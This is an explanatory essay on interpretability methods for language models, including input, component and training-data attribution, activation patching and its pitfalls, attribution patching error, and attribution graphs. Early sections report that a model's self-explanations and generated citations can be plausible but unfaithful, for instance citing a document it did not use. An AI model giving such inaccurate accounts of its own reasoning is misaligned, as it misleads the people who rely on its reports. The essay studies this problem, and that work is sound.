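# Three kinds of AI explanation: attribution to internal parts, tracing to sources, and self-explanation in words

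## Three questions behind a request to explain an output

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It splits its prompt into tokens (words or fragments of words), computes a score for every token that could come next, picks one, appends it and repeats the process. Computing the scores takes billions of arithmetic operations, using constants that no programmer chose, so a user who wonders why the model gave a certain answer cannot find the line of code responsible. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain such answers. Its methods produce quite different kinds of explanation.

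In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available model from Meta, the one-sentence document "Kampala is the capital of Uganda" and asked, "What is the capital of Uganda?" They instructed the model to use the document and mark it "[1]" if it was relevant, and otherwise to answer from prior knowledge without a mark. A model that follows these instructions writes "Kampala [1]".

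People who ask why a model wrote something may want one of three kinds of explanation. An engineer may want attribution to internal parts, which identifies the parts of the model that pushed "Kampala" and "[1]" ahead of the alternatives. A fact-checker may want source tracing, which identifies the text the answer came from. The supplied document is only one candidate, because the training data must have mentioned Uganda's capital many times. Almost anyone else would simply ask the model "why did you say that?" and read its self-explanation. The three answers need not agree. Khan and Bhuyan (2026) point out in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* that a system can return the right answer and cite a source that it did not use.

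### Weights, activations and units

The model computes its output through a long chain of multiplications and additions, and the numbers it multiplies by are its weights, also called parameters. Training sets these weights. In machine learning generally, a loss function measures how far the model's outputs are from the data, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the parameters to reduce that distance (Räz, 2024, *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*). For a language model, the data are text and the output is a prediction of the next token, so a training step adjusts the weights in the direction that would have made the true next token more probable. The weights stay fixed after training. Running the trained model on a prompt is called inference.

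At inference, the model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The numbers it computes along the way, called activations, depend on the prompt, whereas its weights are the same for every prompt. In the "Kampala [1]" example, anything the model learned about Uganda in training is stored in the weights. The sentence in Document 1 doesn't change the weights, so it can affect the answer only through the activations it produces.

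A unit, or component, is any part of the model to which a researcher assigns an effect. It can be a neuron, which holds one activation; an attention head, which moves information from one token's position to another's; an MLP layer, which transforms the vector at each position separately; or a learned feature, a pattern across many activations that a second program has identified. The model doesn't determine which units to use, so researchers can choose different ones, and their lists of causes will then be hard to compare.

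### Faithful and plausible

An explanation of "Kampala [1]" can be good in two unrelated ways. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to humans, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. If the model, when asked, replies "I took it from Document 1", that explanation is equally plausible whether the document led to the answer or had no effect on it.

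Their worst case is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing explanation, and believes the explanation shows how the model reached that prediction. If it doesn't, the judge is worse off than with no explanation. They also imagine a system that highlights the "important" words of a text, but picks random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would work better with this system because they could use the highlights to tell when the model is right, even though none of the highlights show how it reached its answer. Better performance by users is therefore no evidence that an explanation is faithful.

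Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) conclude that human judgement should play no part in measuring faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's workings would already understand the model and not need the explanation. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, calls human evaluation a gold standard in many cases. That may well be true for usefulness, but for faithfulness Jacovi and Goldberg's argument looks hard to refute. The tests that researchers have since applied to self-explanations mostly intervene on the model or its input instead of polling readers.

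Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Any explanation shorter than the full computation loses information, so for some inputs it will not match what the model does. Jacovi and Goldberg think a strictly faithful explanation will probably never be found, and would rather know how faithful a method is for a particular model and particular inputs.

### One word, four uses

Much confusion comes from the word "attribution". Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, go back to the dictionary, where to attribute something is to explain it by indicating a cause. Researchers indicate causes of four different kinds:

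- Input attribution (or feature attribution) assigns a score to each part of the prompt, such as the token "Uganda".
- Component attribution assigns a score to each unit inside the model, such as one attention head.
- Training data attribution assigns a score to each training example, such as an encyclopedia page about Uganda.
- Attribution to a cited document is the "[1]" itself, a link from a statement to a text.

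The citation differs from the others because the model wrote it, by the same process that wrote "Kampala", rather than it being computed from outside. Wallat and colleagues therefore class citations that a model generates along with its answer as a form of self-explanation. Although "[1]" looks like the result of source tracing, it has the same standing as any other remark the model makes about itself.

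Zhang and colleagues argue that the differences among the other three are mostly historical. Input attribution developed in explainable AI, training data attribution in work on the value of datasets, and component attribution in mechanistic interpretability (the attempt to reverse-engineer a network's internal algorithms). Each community invented its own vocabulary, but according to Zhang and colleagues, all three kinds of attribution assign scores using the same few techniques.

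### Three recipes for a score

Write f(x) for the number that needs explaining, for instance the score that the model gives to "Kampala" after the prompt x. The first recipe is to perturb and measure. Take element i away, compute f again, and record the drop:

score of i = f(x) − f(x without i)

The second is to take a gradient, the slope of f as element i changes by a tiny amount:

score of i = ∂f/∂xᵢ

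The third fits a linear model to many perturbations. Switch elements on and off in many combinations, with zᵢ = 1 when element i is present and 0 when it is absent, and find the weighted sum that best predicts the results:

f(z) ≈ b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_d z_d, and the score of i is wᵢ

Each recipe works on prompts, on training sets and on the model's insides, with some change in what "element" means.

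| | Parts of the prompt | Training examples | Internal units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturb and measure | Blank out a word and run the model again | Leave out an example and train the model again | Overwrite an activation and finish the run |
| Take a gradient | Slope of the output with respect to a token's vector | Match between the gradient for a training example and the gradient for the answer | Slope with respect to an activation, times the change a swap would make |
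| Fit a linear model | LIME: fit to prompts with parts missing | Datamodels: fit to models trained on subsets | COAR: fit to runs with sets of units disabled |

Input attribution is the easiest of the three to try. Occlusion, the pioneering perturbation method, slid grey squares over an image and measured how the prediction changed. The text version deletes words. Deleting Document 1 and replacing it with an unrelated sentence are different comparisons, so they can give different scores. Gradient methods compute a slope for every token with one forward and one backward pass through the model, while perturbation needs at least one run per token. But a slope describes the effect of tiny changes, so using it to estimate the effect of removing a whole word is a guess. Zhang and colleagues cite tests in which gradient methods contradicted each other and sometimes did no better than random baselines.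 Integrated Gradients, a popular fix, adds up the slopes along a path from an empty baseline to the actual input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) warns that most attribution scores are associations relative to a chosen reference, and are causal effects only under assumptions that authors rarely state.

Removing one element at a time also misses teamwork between elements. The usual remedy is the Shapley value, which game theorists devised to divide a payoff among cooperating players. It considers every subset S of the other d − 1 elements, measures what element i adds to each, and averages:

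φᵢ = (1/d) Σ_S [f(S with i) − f(S)] / C(d−1, |S|)

Here C(d−1, |S|) is the number of subsets of the same size as S. Zhang and colleagues print the formula without the factor 1/d, but the scores need it to add up to the total effect, as they say the scores should. Exact computation takes 2^d evaluations, which is infeasible even for a fifty-token prompt, so people approximate. The best-known approximation is SHAP, from *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). The paper treats the explanation as a small model itself and shows that six earlier methods belong to one additive family.

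The algebra carries over between columns, with exceptions that Zhang and colleagues concede, such as methods that fit a decision tree instead of a line, or that first learn new units with a separate network. The recipes also overlap, since a linear fit needs perturbations to fit to. The table doesn't show differences in compute or meaning. Removing a word from the prompt takes one more run, while removing an example from the training data requires training a new model, so the training-data column consists largely of approximations. The unified view is still useful because a defect in a recipe shows up in all three columns.

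Self-explanation doesn't fit in the table because all three recipes start from a fixed list of elements, measure f from outside, and return one number per element. When asked why it wrote "Kampala", a model runs f again on a longer prompt and returns more text, without removing an element, computing a slope or fitting a line. If asked to rate the importance of each word in its prompt, it will produce numbers, but those are also just text generated as a likely continuation. Jacovi and Goldberg make the same point about explanations from a separate text generator that learned from human-written examples, where plausibility dominates and nothing guarantees faithfulness. Self-explanations may still be true, since a model might have some route from its own activations to an accurate report, but evidence for such a route has to come from somewhere other than the report.

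### When either of two causes would do

Perturbing and measuring relies on the old idea that removing a cause removes its effect. *Causes and Conditions*, by the philosopher J. L. Mackie (1965), showed how little of ordinary causal talk fits this idea. In Mackie's example, experts say that a short-circuit caused a house fire. The short-circuit was not necessary, because an overturned oil stove could also have started a fire. It was not sufficient either, because there would have been no fire without inflammable material nearby, or with a sprinkler in the right spot. According to Mackie, the experts mean that the short-circuit was an indispensable part of a set of conditions that together sufficed, and that no other sufficient set was present that day. He called such a part an INUS condition, meaning an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition.

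The condition about other sufficient sets causes a problem for "Kampala [1]". Suppose that either the document or the weights alone would have produced "Kampala". The model then still writes "Kampala" if we delete the document, or if we keep the document and disable whatever in the weights stores the fact, so each test on its own shows an effect of zero.

Philosophers call an effect overdetermined when it has two or more causes and each would have been enough to produce it. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, gives the standard example, in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment and either rock would have broken it. If Suzy had not thrown, the bottle would still have shattered, and the same is true of Billy, so by this simple test neither rock broke the bottle. Mueller then applies the example to two neurons that both feed a third. Either can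 bring the third close to its maximum activation, so when both are active, the second adds almost nothing. A researcher who switches off one neuron at a time sees almost no change and rules out both as causes.

The recipes do not all fail in the same way, as a little arithmetic shows. Let the output be 1 if the model writes "Kampala" and 0 if not, and let there be two possible causes. In one world either suffices; in another, both have to be present. (For the gradient, let the output rise with the sum of the two causes until it hits a ceiling of 1 in the first world, and equal their product in the second.)

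| Score for each cause | Either suffices | Both needed |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one and measure | 0 | 1 |
| Gradient at the actual input | 0 | 1 |
| Linear fit to all four combinations | ½ | ½ |
| Shapley value | ½ | ½ |

Removal and gradients miss both causes in the first world. The linear fit and the Shapley value find them, but give the same scores in the second world, where the causal arrangement is the opposite. A reader therefore can't determine from any single column of scores which world describes the model. Determining that requires removing both causes together and also supplying each one alone. Mueller recommends much the same, disabling a unit where it is active and injecting its activity where it isn't, but admits that searching through all combinations of units is infeasible.

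A related case, preemption, is easier to detect. Suzy's rock hits first, and Billy's would have done the job only if hers had missed. Researchers have found language models in which disabling one attention head makes another take over, which reveals the backup. Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated strict overdetermination among the units of a large language model, and that parallel contributions usually add up, so each has some measurable effect. It is easier to argue that a document and the model's memory are redundant, at least for a question as easy as Uganda's capital.

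Mackie also gives an example of a cause that passes the simple test even though two sufficient conditions were present. A cricket team's wicket-keeper, who is also a good batsman, gets hurt during a match. He cannot bat, and his substitute drops a vital catch. Either misfortune alone would have lost the match, so neither was necessary, but the injury caused both, and without it the team would have won. Similarly, both routes to "Kampala" depend on the word "Uganda" in the question. If the word were "Kenya", the document would be irrelevant and memory would supply "Nairobi". A removal test will therefore tend to give high scores to whatever the routes share and low scores to the routes themselves, even though the fact-checker was asking about the routes.

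### More than one correct answer

None of this means that one of the three requests is the proper one. Räz treats a scientific explanation as, roughly, an answer to a why-question, and notes that philosophers of science have tried for decades without agreeing on a single theory of explanation. Part of the reason is that people can use the same words to ask different questions. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" may mean why Adam and not someone else, and the answer is that there was no one else there. It may also mean why the apple and not the pie, and the answer is that Adam is watching his diet. Both answers are true, and they don't conflict.

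Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, reaches the same view from the idea that a cause is something one could manipulate to change the effect. Asked why a model classifies an image as it does, one person may point to certain features of the image and another to the mix of labels in the training data. The first answer shows how to change the output for similar images, and the second shows how to change the classifier by giving it different data. Yao adds that a lower-level explanation doesn't automatically replace a higher-level one. For example, nobody explains what a program does by tracking electrons through the processor, even though the program physically depends on them.

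"Why Kampala and not Nairobi?" and "why a citation mark and not a full stop?" are likewise different questions about the same five-second exchange, and the units that explain one choice may have little to do with the other. But pluralism has a limit, and Räz insists that explanations must fit the facts. "I took it from Document 1" answers the question about texts. If the document did not influence the output, that answer is wrong, even if the other questions have many correct answers.

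## Scoring units and weights by changing them

Researchers can use activation patching to study why a model answers "Kampala" and not "Nairobi". They run the model on the original prompt and on a second prompt whose right answer is "Nairobi", then copy an activation from one run into the other. If the output moves from one answer towards the other, the unit that produced the activation carries some of the difference between the prompts.

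### Clean, corrupted, patched

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the procedure as three runs of the model. For the Uganda example, with the measurement as a fourth step, it would go as follows:

1. Clean run. The model processes the sentence "Kampala is the capital of Uganda" and the question about Uganda's capital. The researcher saves the activations.
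2. Corrupted run. The model processes "Nairobi is the capital of Kenya" and the same question about Kenya. The researcher notes the output.
3. Patched run. The model processes the Kenyan prompt again, but at one unit the researcher overwrites the activation with the one saved from the clean run. All later layers compute with the replaced value.
4. Measurement. The researcher compares the output of the patched run with the other two outputs.

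Zhang and Nanda recommend measuring the output as a logit difference. A logit is the raw score that the model gives to a possible next token before it converts the scores into probabilities, so the difference here is the logit of "Kampala" minus the logit of "Nairobi". Dividing by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs makes different experiments comparable:

score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

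Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the clean run, which makes "Kampala" about 55 times as probable as "Nairobi", and −2 in the corrupted run, which makes "Nairobi" about seven times as probable as "Kampala". If patching one attention head brings the difference up to 2.5, then

score = (2.5 − (−2)) / (4 − (−2)) = 4.5 / 6 = 0.75

A score of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and a score of 1 means it fully restored the clean output. Scores can also fall below 0 or above 1, and a unit that suppresses "Kampala" gets a negative score.

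The scores for a whole model can add up to far more than 1, so the 0.75 is not a share of the credit. An activation saved from a late layer already reflects the clean prompt's effect on all the layers before it. If one head copies "Kampala" out of the document and a later layer passes it on, both may score 0.75. Shapley values, by contrast, divide a fixed total among the units.

The score also depends on the output measure. Suppose "Kampala" and "Nairobi" are the only candidates. Logit differences of −2, 2.5 and 4 correspond to probabilities for "Kampala" of 12%, 92% and 98%, so the same patch scores 0.93 if the researcher measures probability. Zhang and Nanda observe that probabilities can also hide units that work against the right answer. If "Kampala" already has a probability near zero in the corrupted run, such a unit can hardly lower it further.

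Running this experiment requires a copy of the model's weights, or at least a way to read and overwrite activations during a run, so a customer who only receives text from a commercial system can't do it. The researcher also has to choose the output measure and the contrast between the prompts, and the contrast matters more.

### The second prompt sets the question

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) discusses the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". If the second prompt is "The Louvre is in", patching finds the units that deal with the landmark. Using the Italian for "The Colosseum is in" instead finds the units that track the language, and may miss the units that recall the fact because both prompts use them.

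For "Kampala [1]" there are at least three sensible contrasts.

| Change to the prompt | Outputs to compare | What a high score locates |
|---|---|---|
| Document and question both switch to Kenya | "Kampala" and "Nairobi" | Units that carry the country or the city, from either source |
| The document names Nairobi as the capital of Uganda | "Kampala" and "Nairobi" | Units that carry the document's statement |
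| The document is about Kenya, the question still about Uganda | "[1]" and no mark | Units behind the choice to cite, a matter for the section on cited documents |

The second contrast works only if the model follows the false document. If the model answers "Kampala" anyway, its output is nearly the same in the clean and corrupted runs, so the score's denominator is close to zero. None of the three contrasts finds units that do the same work for both prompts. For example, a unit that marks the question as one about capitals can score 0 even when it is essential to the answer.

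Some researchers corrupt the prompt by adding random noise to the vectors of its key tokens, so they don't have to write a second prompt. Meng and colleagues (2022) used this method and concluded that factual recall happens mainly in the early-to-middle MLP layers. Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment on GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, with 145 pairs of factual prompts, and compared noise with swapping in a similar name of the same length. Noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, but the peak hardly stood out with swapped names. Across their variations of the experiment, the peak was two to five times higher with noise.

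They found a similar disagreement on a grammatical task called indirect object identification. Given "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", the small version of GPT-2 continues with "Mary", and Wang and colleagues (2023) had already identified the attention heads responsible. Adding noise and swapping names picked out different heads. Measured by logit difference, each method found only one of the three "name mover" heads, which copy the name into the output. Under noise, one head that helps with the task appeared to harm it, because the noise had largely wiped out its normal behaviour of signalling that a name has occurred twice.

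Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model into states that ordinary text never produces, though they call their evidence tentative. In some arithmetic tasks, swapping tokens gave a sharper peak than adding noise. An advantage of swapping is that the researcher can state in words how the two prompts differ.

Ablation skips the second run and overwrites an activation with zero or with its average over many prompts. Zero has no special meaning inside a network, so using it can also put the model into an unfamiliar state. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability*, note that researchers disagree about which replacement is best.

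### Restoring an answer and breaking it

Patching an activation from the clean run into the corrupted run tests sufficiency. If "Kampala" comes back, that one activation was enough to restore it, given everything else the two prompts have in common. Heimersheim and Nanda call this denoising. The opposite patch, noising, puts a corrupted activation into the clean run and tests necessity. If "Kampala" disappears, the clean activation was necessary for the answer.

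The two tests can find different units, as in the two arrangements that caused trouble for removal tests. In one, either of two units is enough for the answer, and in the other, the model needs both. In the ideal case, one patching direction finds only the units in the first arrangement, and the other finds only those in the second.

| Patch to one of the two units | Either unit suffices | Both units needed |
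|---|---|---|
| Clean activation into corrupted run | Answer returns | No change |
| Corrupted activation into clean run | No change | Answer breaks |

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference between noising and denoising with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer turns the combination into "Prize". Noising finds the head, the neuron and the two input words, because corrupting any one of them breaks the answer. Denoising finds only the neuron, because its saved activation already contains the result of everything before it. Restoring the head alone doesn't bring back the answer if the second word is still wrong.

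Real models have imperfect versions of the arrangement in which either part is enough. When Wang and colleagues ablated a name mover head, a backup head that doesn't normally do this job took over. McGrath and colleagues (2023) called this the Hydra effect. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, McGrath and colleagues found that the backup makes up for about 70% of the lost contribution.

Suppose a head adds 2 to the logit difference. When a researcher ablates it, its backup adds 1.4, so the measured loss is only 0.6. The clean and corrupted runs are 6 apart, as before, so the head scores 0.10 instead of 0.33. Another head that adds 0.8 but has no backup scores 0.13 and ranks above it. A low score from an ablation can therefore mean that the unit does little, or that another unit can do the same work.

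Heimersheim and Nanda find it reassuring that the remaining 0.3 is usually enough to reveal an important head. This helps researchers find the head but not rank it, and they can't correct low scores by dividing by 0.3 unless they know which units have backups. In their survey of mechanistic interpretability, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give redundant pathways as a reason strict necessity and sufficiency are so hard to establish.

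### How far a high score goes

A high score is causal evidence, because changing the unit changed the output. It doesn't show that the model stores the fact in that unit. The head that scored 0.75, for example, may only have passed on information that an earlier layer retrieved. The score also doesn't show whether the unit affects the output directly or through another unit. Researchers test this with path patching, which replaces the unit's activation only in the input to one chosen later unit.

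A patch can also produce effects that never occur in the unmodified model. An activation from a prompt about Uganda may not fit into a run about Kenya, a limit that *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024) describes an "interpretability illusion" in patches that replace only part of an activation. The output changes as expected, but the patch may have done this by activating a normally dormant pathway.

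*From Approximation to Emergence* therefore calls for a pattern of results. Patching should restore the behaviour, ablation should destroy it, and the effect should carry over to new prompts, with patches to unrelated units as controls. By that standard, a score of 0.75 on one pair of prompts is a reason to investigate further.

### One backward pass instead of billions of runs

Patching every unit takes one run per unit for every pair of prompts. For Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, a prompt of 1,024 tokens gives 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position, as Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, point out. Attribution patching, which takes its name from Neel Nanda's post *Attribution Patching*, replaces those runs with an estimate:

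estimated effect = (a_corrupted − a_clean) · ∂L/∂a

Here a is the unit's activation, L is the output measure, and ∂L/∂a is the slope at the clean activation. The estimate multiplies the size of the swap by the effect, per unit of change, of a tiny step in that direction. Two forward passes give the activations for the two prompts and one backward pass gives all the slopes, so three passes score every unit in the model.

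The estimate is wrong when the slope at the start poorly predicts the effect of the full change. This often happens with attention. If a head gives 99.8% of its attention to one token and the swap would cut this to 12%, the slope predicts a drop of about 2 percentage points instead of 88, because attention follows an S-shaped curve that is almost flat near the top. The estimate therefore misses a very important unit.

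Kramár and colleagues found a second kind of miss, in which a unit's direct effect and its effect through later layers nearly cancel. The head with a backup would be an example if it contributes 2 directly and the backup offsets 1.4, leaving a true total of 0.6. If the approximation overstates the offset by a third, the estimate drops to 0.13. Their improved version recomputes the attention weights exactly. It also repeats the estimate, blocking the gradient at a different layer each time, so that some estimates leave out the opposing effect.

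Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the error in fourteen combinations of model and task. They took the five units with the largest true effects and expressed the average error as a percentage of the range of true effects. It ran from 7% to 69%. Their analysis puts most of the error down to the way the whole downstream network bends, and hardly any to the curve at the patched unit itself. With δ for the change in activation and H for the matrix of second derivatives, the leading part of the error is

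error ≈ ½ δᵀHδ

One extra backward pass computes this term, and adding it to the estimate gives a corrected score. For large swaps, the method splits δ into several smaller steps and corrects each one.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect objects | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect objects | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
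| Pythia-410M, indirect objects | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

The correction works well for indirect objects, apart from one overshoot, but barely helps with facts. This may be partly because Zhang and Wang put a random token in the third position of the factual prompts, a much rougher change than replacing Uganda with Kenya. But they did the same in a task about comparing numbers, where the errors were mostly smaller, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation. They also argue that the fixes by Kramár and colleagues are incomplete because they address only local curvature. They base this argument on analysis, since they left that method out of their comparison on the grounds that it scores units of a different size.

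Kramár and colleagues advise using the estimates as a filter and then patching the top-ranked units properly. This removes units with inflated estimates but can't recover those the filter missed. In GPT-2, Zhang and Wang found a head that ranked 7th by true effect and 27th by estimate, so a researcher who checked only the top twenty would have missed it. As a safeguard, Kramár and colleagues patch random groups of the discarded units, where a large combined effect suggests that the group contains an important unit. Zhang and Wang instead flag a unit when the correction term is large compared with the estimate. On Pythia-410M, their recommended threshold caught 89% of the badly wrong estimates, but it flagged 40% of all units.

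*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) builds on the observation that a few units account for most of the error and that a unit's error is consistent across prompts of the same task. The method patches those few units exactly and uses their errors to adjust the estimates for the others. Other researchers have trained models to predict the results of patching, an approach that belongs with the methods that put activations into words.

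### Fitting a line to many ablations

Patching one unit at a time measures each unit's effect while the others work normally. *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (Shah, Ilyas and Mądry, 2024) introduces COAR (component attribution via regression), whose scores are designed to predict what happens when many units are disabled together. COAR disables a random 5% or 10% of the units, records the output, and repeats this tens of thousands of times for the same input. It then fits a linear model to the results, as LIME does for parts of a prompt, and uses each unit's coefficient as its score.

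Shah and colleagues tested the method mainly on image classifiers. For ResNet-50, with 22,720 filters as its units, they ran 100,000 random ablations per image. Predictions from the fitted scores had a correlation of 0.65 with the true results of new random ablations, compared with 0.34 for scores from disabling one filter at a time. A sum of fixed contributions works surprisingly well for such a nonlinear system, and they acknowledge that they had no prior reason to expect this. They report that the method also gives predictive scores for two small language models, GPT-2 and Phi-2.

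The scores apply to a model with a particular share of its units disabled. On a smaller image classifier, the correlation was 0.74 when the test disabled 10% of the units, as in the fitting, and 0.68 when it disabled 15%. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) disables 75% of the attention heads, 10,000 times per example. Disabling so many heads gives backups less chance to hide a head's contribution, but the remaining quarter may also work quite differently from the whole model.

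A linear fit's score for a unit with a backup depends on how many units the researcher disables. Suppose two units are either interchangeable or both needed, and let z₁ and z₂ be 1 when a unit works and 0 when it doesn't. Then

either suffices: f = z₁ + z₂ − z₁z₂

both needed: f = z₁z₂

If each unit works with probability p, independently of the other, the fit scores each unit 1 − p in the first case and p in the second. With 10% of the units disabled, the scores are 0.1 and 0.9, so an interchangeable unit gets a low score, like one that does little. With 75% disabled they are 0.75 and 0.25, and with half disabled both are 0.5. Adding a term for the pair would distinguish the cases whatever share of units is disabled, since its coefficient is −1 in the first and +1 in the second. Fitting a term for every pair is difficult because there are so many, about 258 million for the filters of ResNet-50.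 *ProxySPEX* (2025) looks for a small set of interactions that matter, and compares the result with a purely linear fit for 96 attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 5,000 random subsets of the heads.

### Editing the weights

For COAR, Shah and colleagues disabled a unit by setting its weights to zero. That change applies to every input, whereas a patch affects a single run. An ablation of weights that leaves the other outputs alone is therefore already a targeted edit to the model. Setting eight of the 22,720 filters in ResNet-50 to zero cut its accuracy on pictures of chain-link fences from 66% to 20% and left its overall accuracy intact. Shah and colleagues also trained a classifier to call any picture with a blue square an aeroplane. Disabling 25 of its units raised accuracy on such pictures from 37% to 84%.

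Hase and colleagues (2023) tested whether the best way to change a fact in a language model is to edit the weights in the layer where the model recalls it. They used causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to locate facts, and found that the layer it identifies does not predict which layer is best to edit. They could also change a fact by editing other layers. Zhang and colleagues cite this work as a case in which component attribution alone was not enough to guide editing.

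Tracing and editing can give different results because they test different things. Researchers trace a fact by restoring an activation and checking whether the old answer comes back, but they edit it by finding any change to the weights that produces a new answer. Overriding "Kampala" at any point on its way to the output may be enough to make a model name a different capital for Uganda, so a successful edit at one layer is weak evidence that the model stored the fact there.

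Shah and colleagues had more success because their edits used the same operation as their measurements, setting weights to zero, while Hase and colleagues compared two different operations. The comparison is imperfect because Shah's group worked mostly with image classifiers and Hase's with facts in language models, but it suggests trusting a score mainly as a prediction of the effect of the intervention that produced it.

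### Splitting weights, or training fewer of them

These methods all score units that come with the architecture, such as heads, layers and filters, but a head does not necessarily do just one job. Braun et al. (2025) and Bushnaq et al. (2025) tried to split the weights themselves into separate mechanisms. The pieces should add up to the original weights, and the model should need only a few of them for any given input. An explanation of the answer "Kampala" would then be the few pieces the model needs to produce it.

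Barez and colleagues also describe a sparse mixture of linear transforms, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2025. It replaces an MLP layer with a collection of simple operations, only a few of which are active at a time. In arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock, one operation can be a rotation that represents addition. The units are operations on the model's activations, which suit arithmetic better than a list of patterns in those activations.

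Gao and colleagues (2026) avoid the splitting problem by forcing many of the model's weights to zero during training. Barez and colleagues explain that the procedure keeps only the largest weights after each step, and keeps fewer as training goes on. In the sparsest models, less than 1% of the weights remain. Each neuron then receives input from only a few others, and the circuits for particular tasks become much smaller. Ablations confirmed that these circuits were necessary and sufficient for their tasks.

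Sparser models are easier to explain but worse at their tasks, although larger sparse models offer a better trade-off than smaller ones. Training them also takes substantially more computing power. Keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights remains difficult, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has about eight billion weights. Sparse training can't explain why Llama wrote "Kampala [1]", because it produces a different model.

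## Joining scores into a circuit

Patching ranks units by their effect on the answer "Kampala", but the ranking doesn't show how they connect or what each one contributes. One unit might represent the country and another the request for its capital, and the ranking would be the same if they swapped roles. A circuit is a claim about how the units connect and what each one does.

Path patching tests such connections one at a time. A method from the AI company Anthropic puts the connections behind one output into a single diagram, called an attribution graph. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model.

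### Swapping neurons for readable features

Neurons are the obvious units for such a diagram, but a single neuron often activates for several unrelated things. A common explanation is that models represent more concepts than they have neurons, so they spread each concept over many neurons. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda point out that a readable feature is typically a combination of extremely many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so a circuit that passes through an MLP layer tends to become unmanageably large. In 2024 they explored transcoders as a way to avoid this problem. A transcoder is a second network that learns to produce the same output as an MLP layer from the same input, but with many more units, only a few of which are active at a time.

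Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read from one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Let x^ℓ be the vector that the model has built up for a token by layer ℓ. The activations a^ℓ of the transcoder's features at that layer, and its imitation ŷ^ℓ of the MLP output, are

a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)

ŷ^ℓ = W_dec^(1→ℓ) a¹ + W_dec^(2→ℓ) a² + … + W_dec^(ℓ→ℓ) a^ℓ

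JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Training adjusts the matrices W to bring ŷ^ℓ close to the true MLP output y^ℓ, with a penalty on active features:

loss = Σ ‖ŷ^ℓ − y^ℓ‖² + λ · (penalty for active features)

A larger λ makes explanations shorter but the copy less accurate. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which an average of 235 are active on each token. Researchers label a feature by reading the texts that activate it, so one that activates on passages about Texas becomes a "Texas" feature.

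### From a rough copy to a graph

Replacing the MLP layers with the transcoder produces a rough copy of the model. In an 18-layer research model, the copy's most likely next token matched the original's about half the time. The test was fairly hard because it used only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. The average reconstruction error was about 11.5% for the research model and 21.7% for Haiku.

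Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct the copy separately for each prompt. They run the original model, record how far off each imitated MLP output is, and add the difference back as a constant, called an error node. They also freeze attention, so each head attends to the same tokens in the same proportions as in the original run, and they freeze the divisors that the model uses to rescale its vectors. On that prompt, the corrected copy gives exactly the same output as the original. Because the correction guarantees this match, the match is not evidence that the two work alike.

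The gain is that everything between one feature and the next is now linear. The effect of a source feature s on a target feature t is

A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t)

where a_s is the source's activation and w(s→t) adds up all the linear paths between them. The effects on a feature sum to its value before the threshold:

h_t = Σ_s A(s→t)

For example, a "say Austin" feature might receive 3 from "Texas" features, 2 from "say a capital" features, 1 directly from "Dallas" features and −0.5 from an error node, for a total of 5.5. Unlike patching scores, these numbers add up to a fixed total. Each is an activation times a slope, much as in attribution patching. Here the slope is exact for the frozen copy, though it can still be inaccurate for the model itself.

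Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so a program prunes the graph. It takes the absolute values of the connections, scales the inputs of each node to sum to 1, and puts them in a matrix M. The influence of every node on every other, over routes of any length, is then

B = M + M² + M³ + … = (I − M)⁻¹ − I

M covers direct connections, M² covers two-step routes, and so on. The program keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, which typically leaves one node in ten and one connection in 500. The program ignores signs, so it can keep a feature for pushing strongly against the answer.

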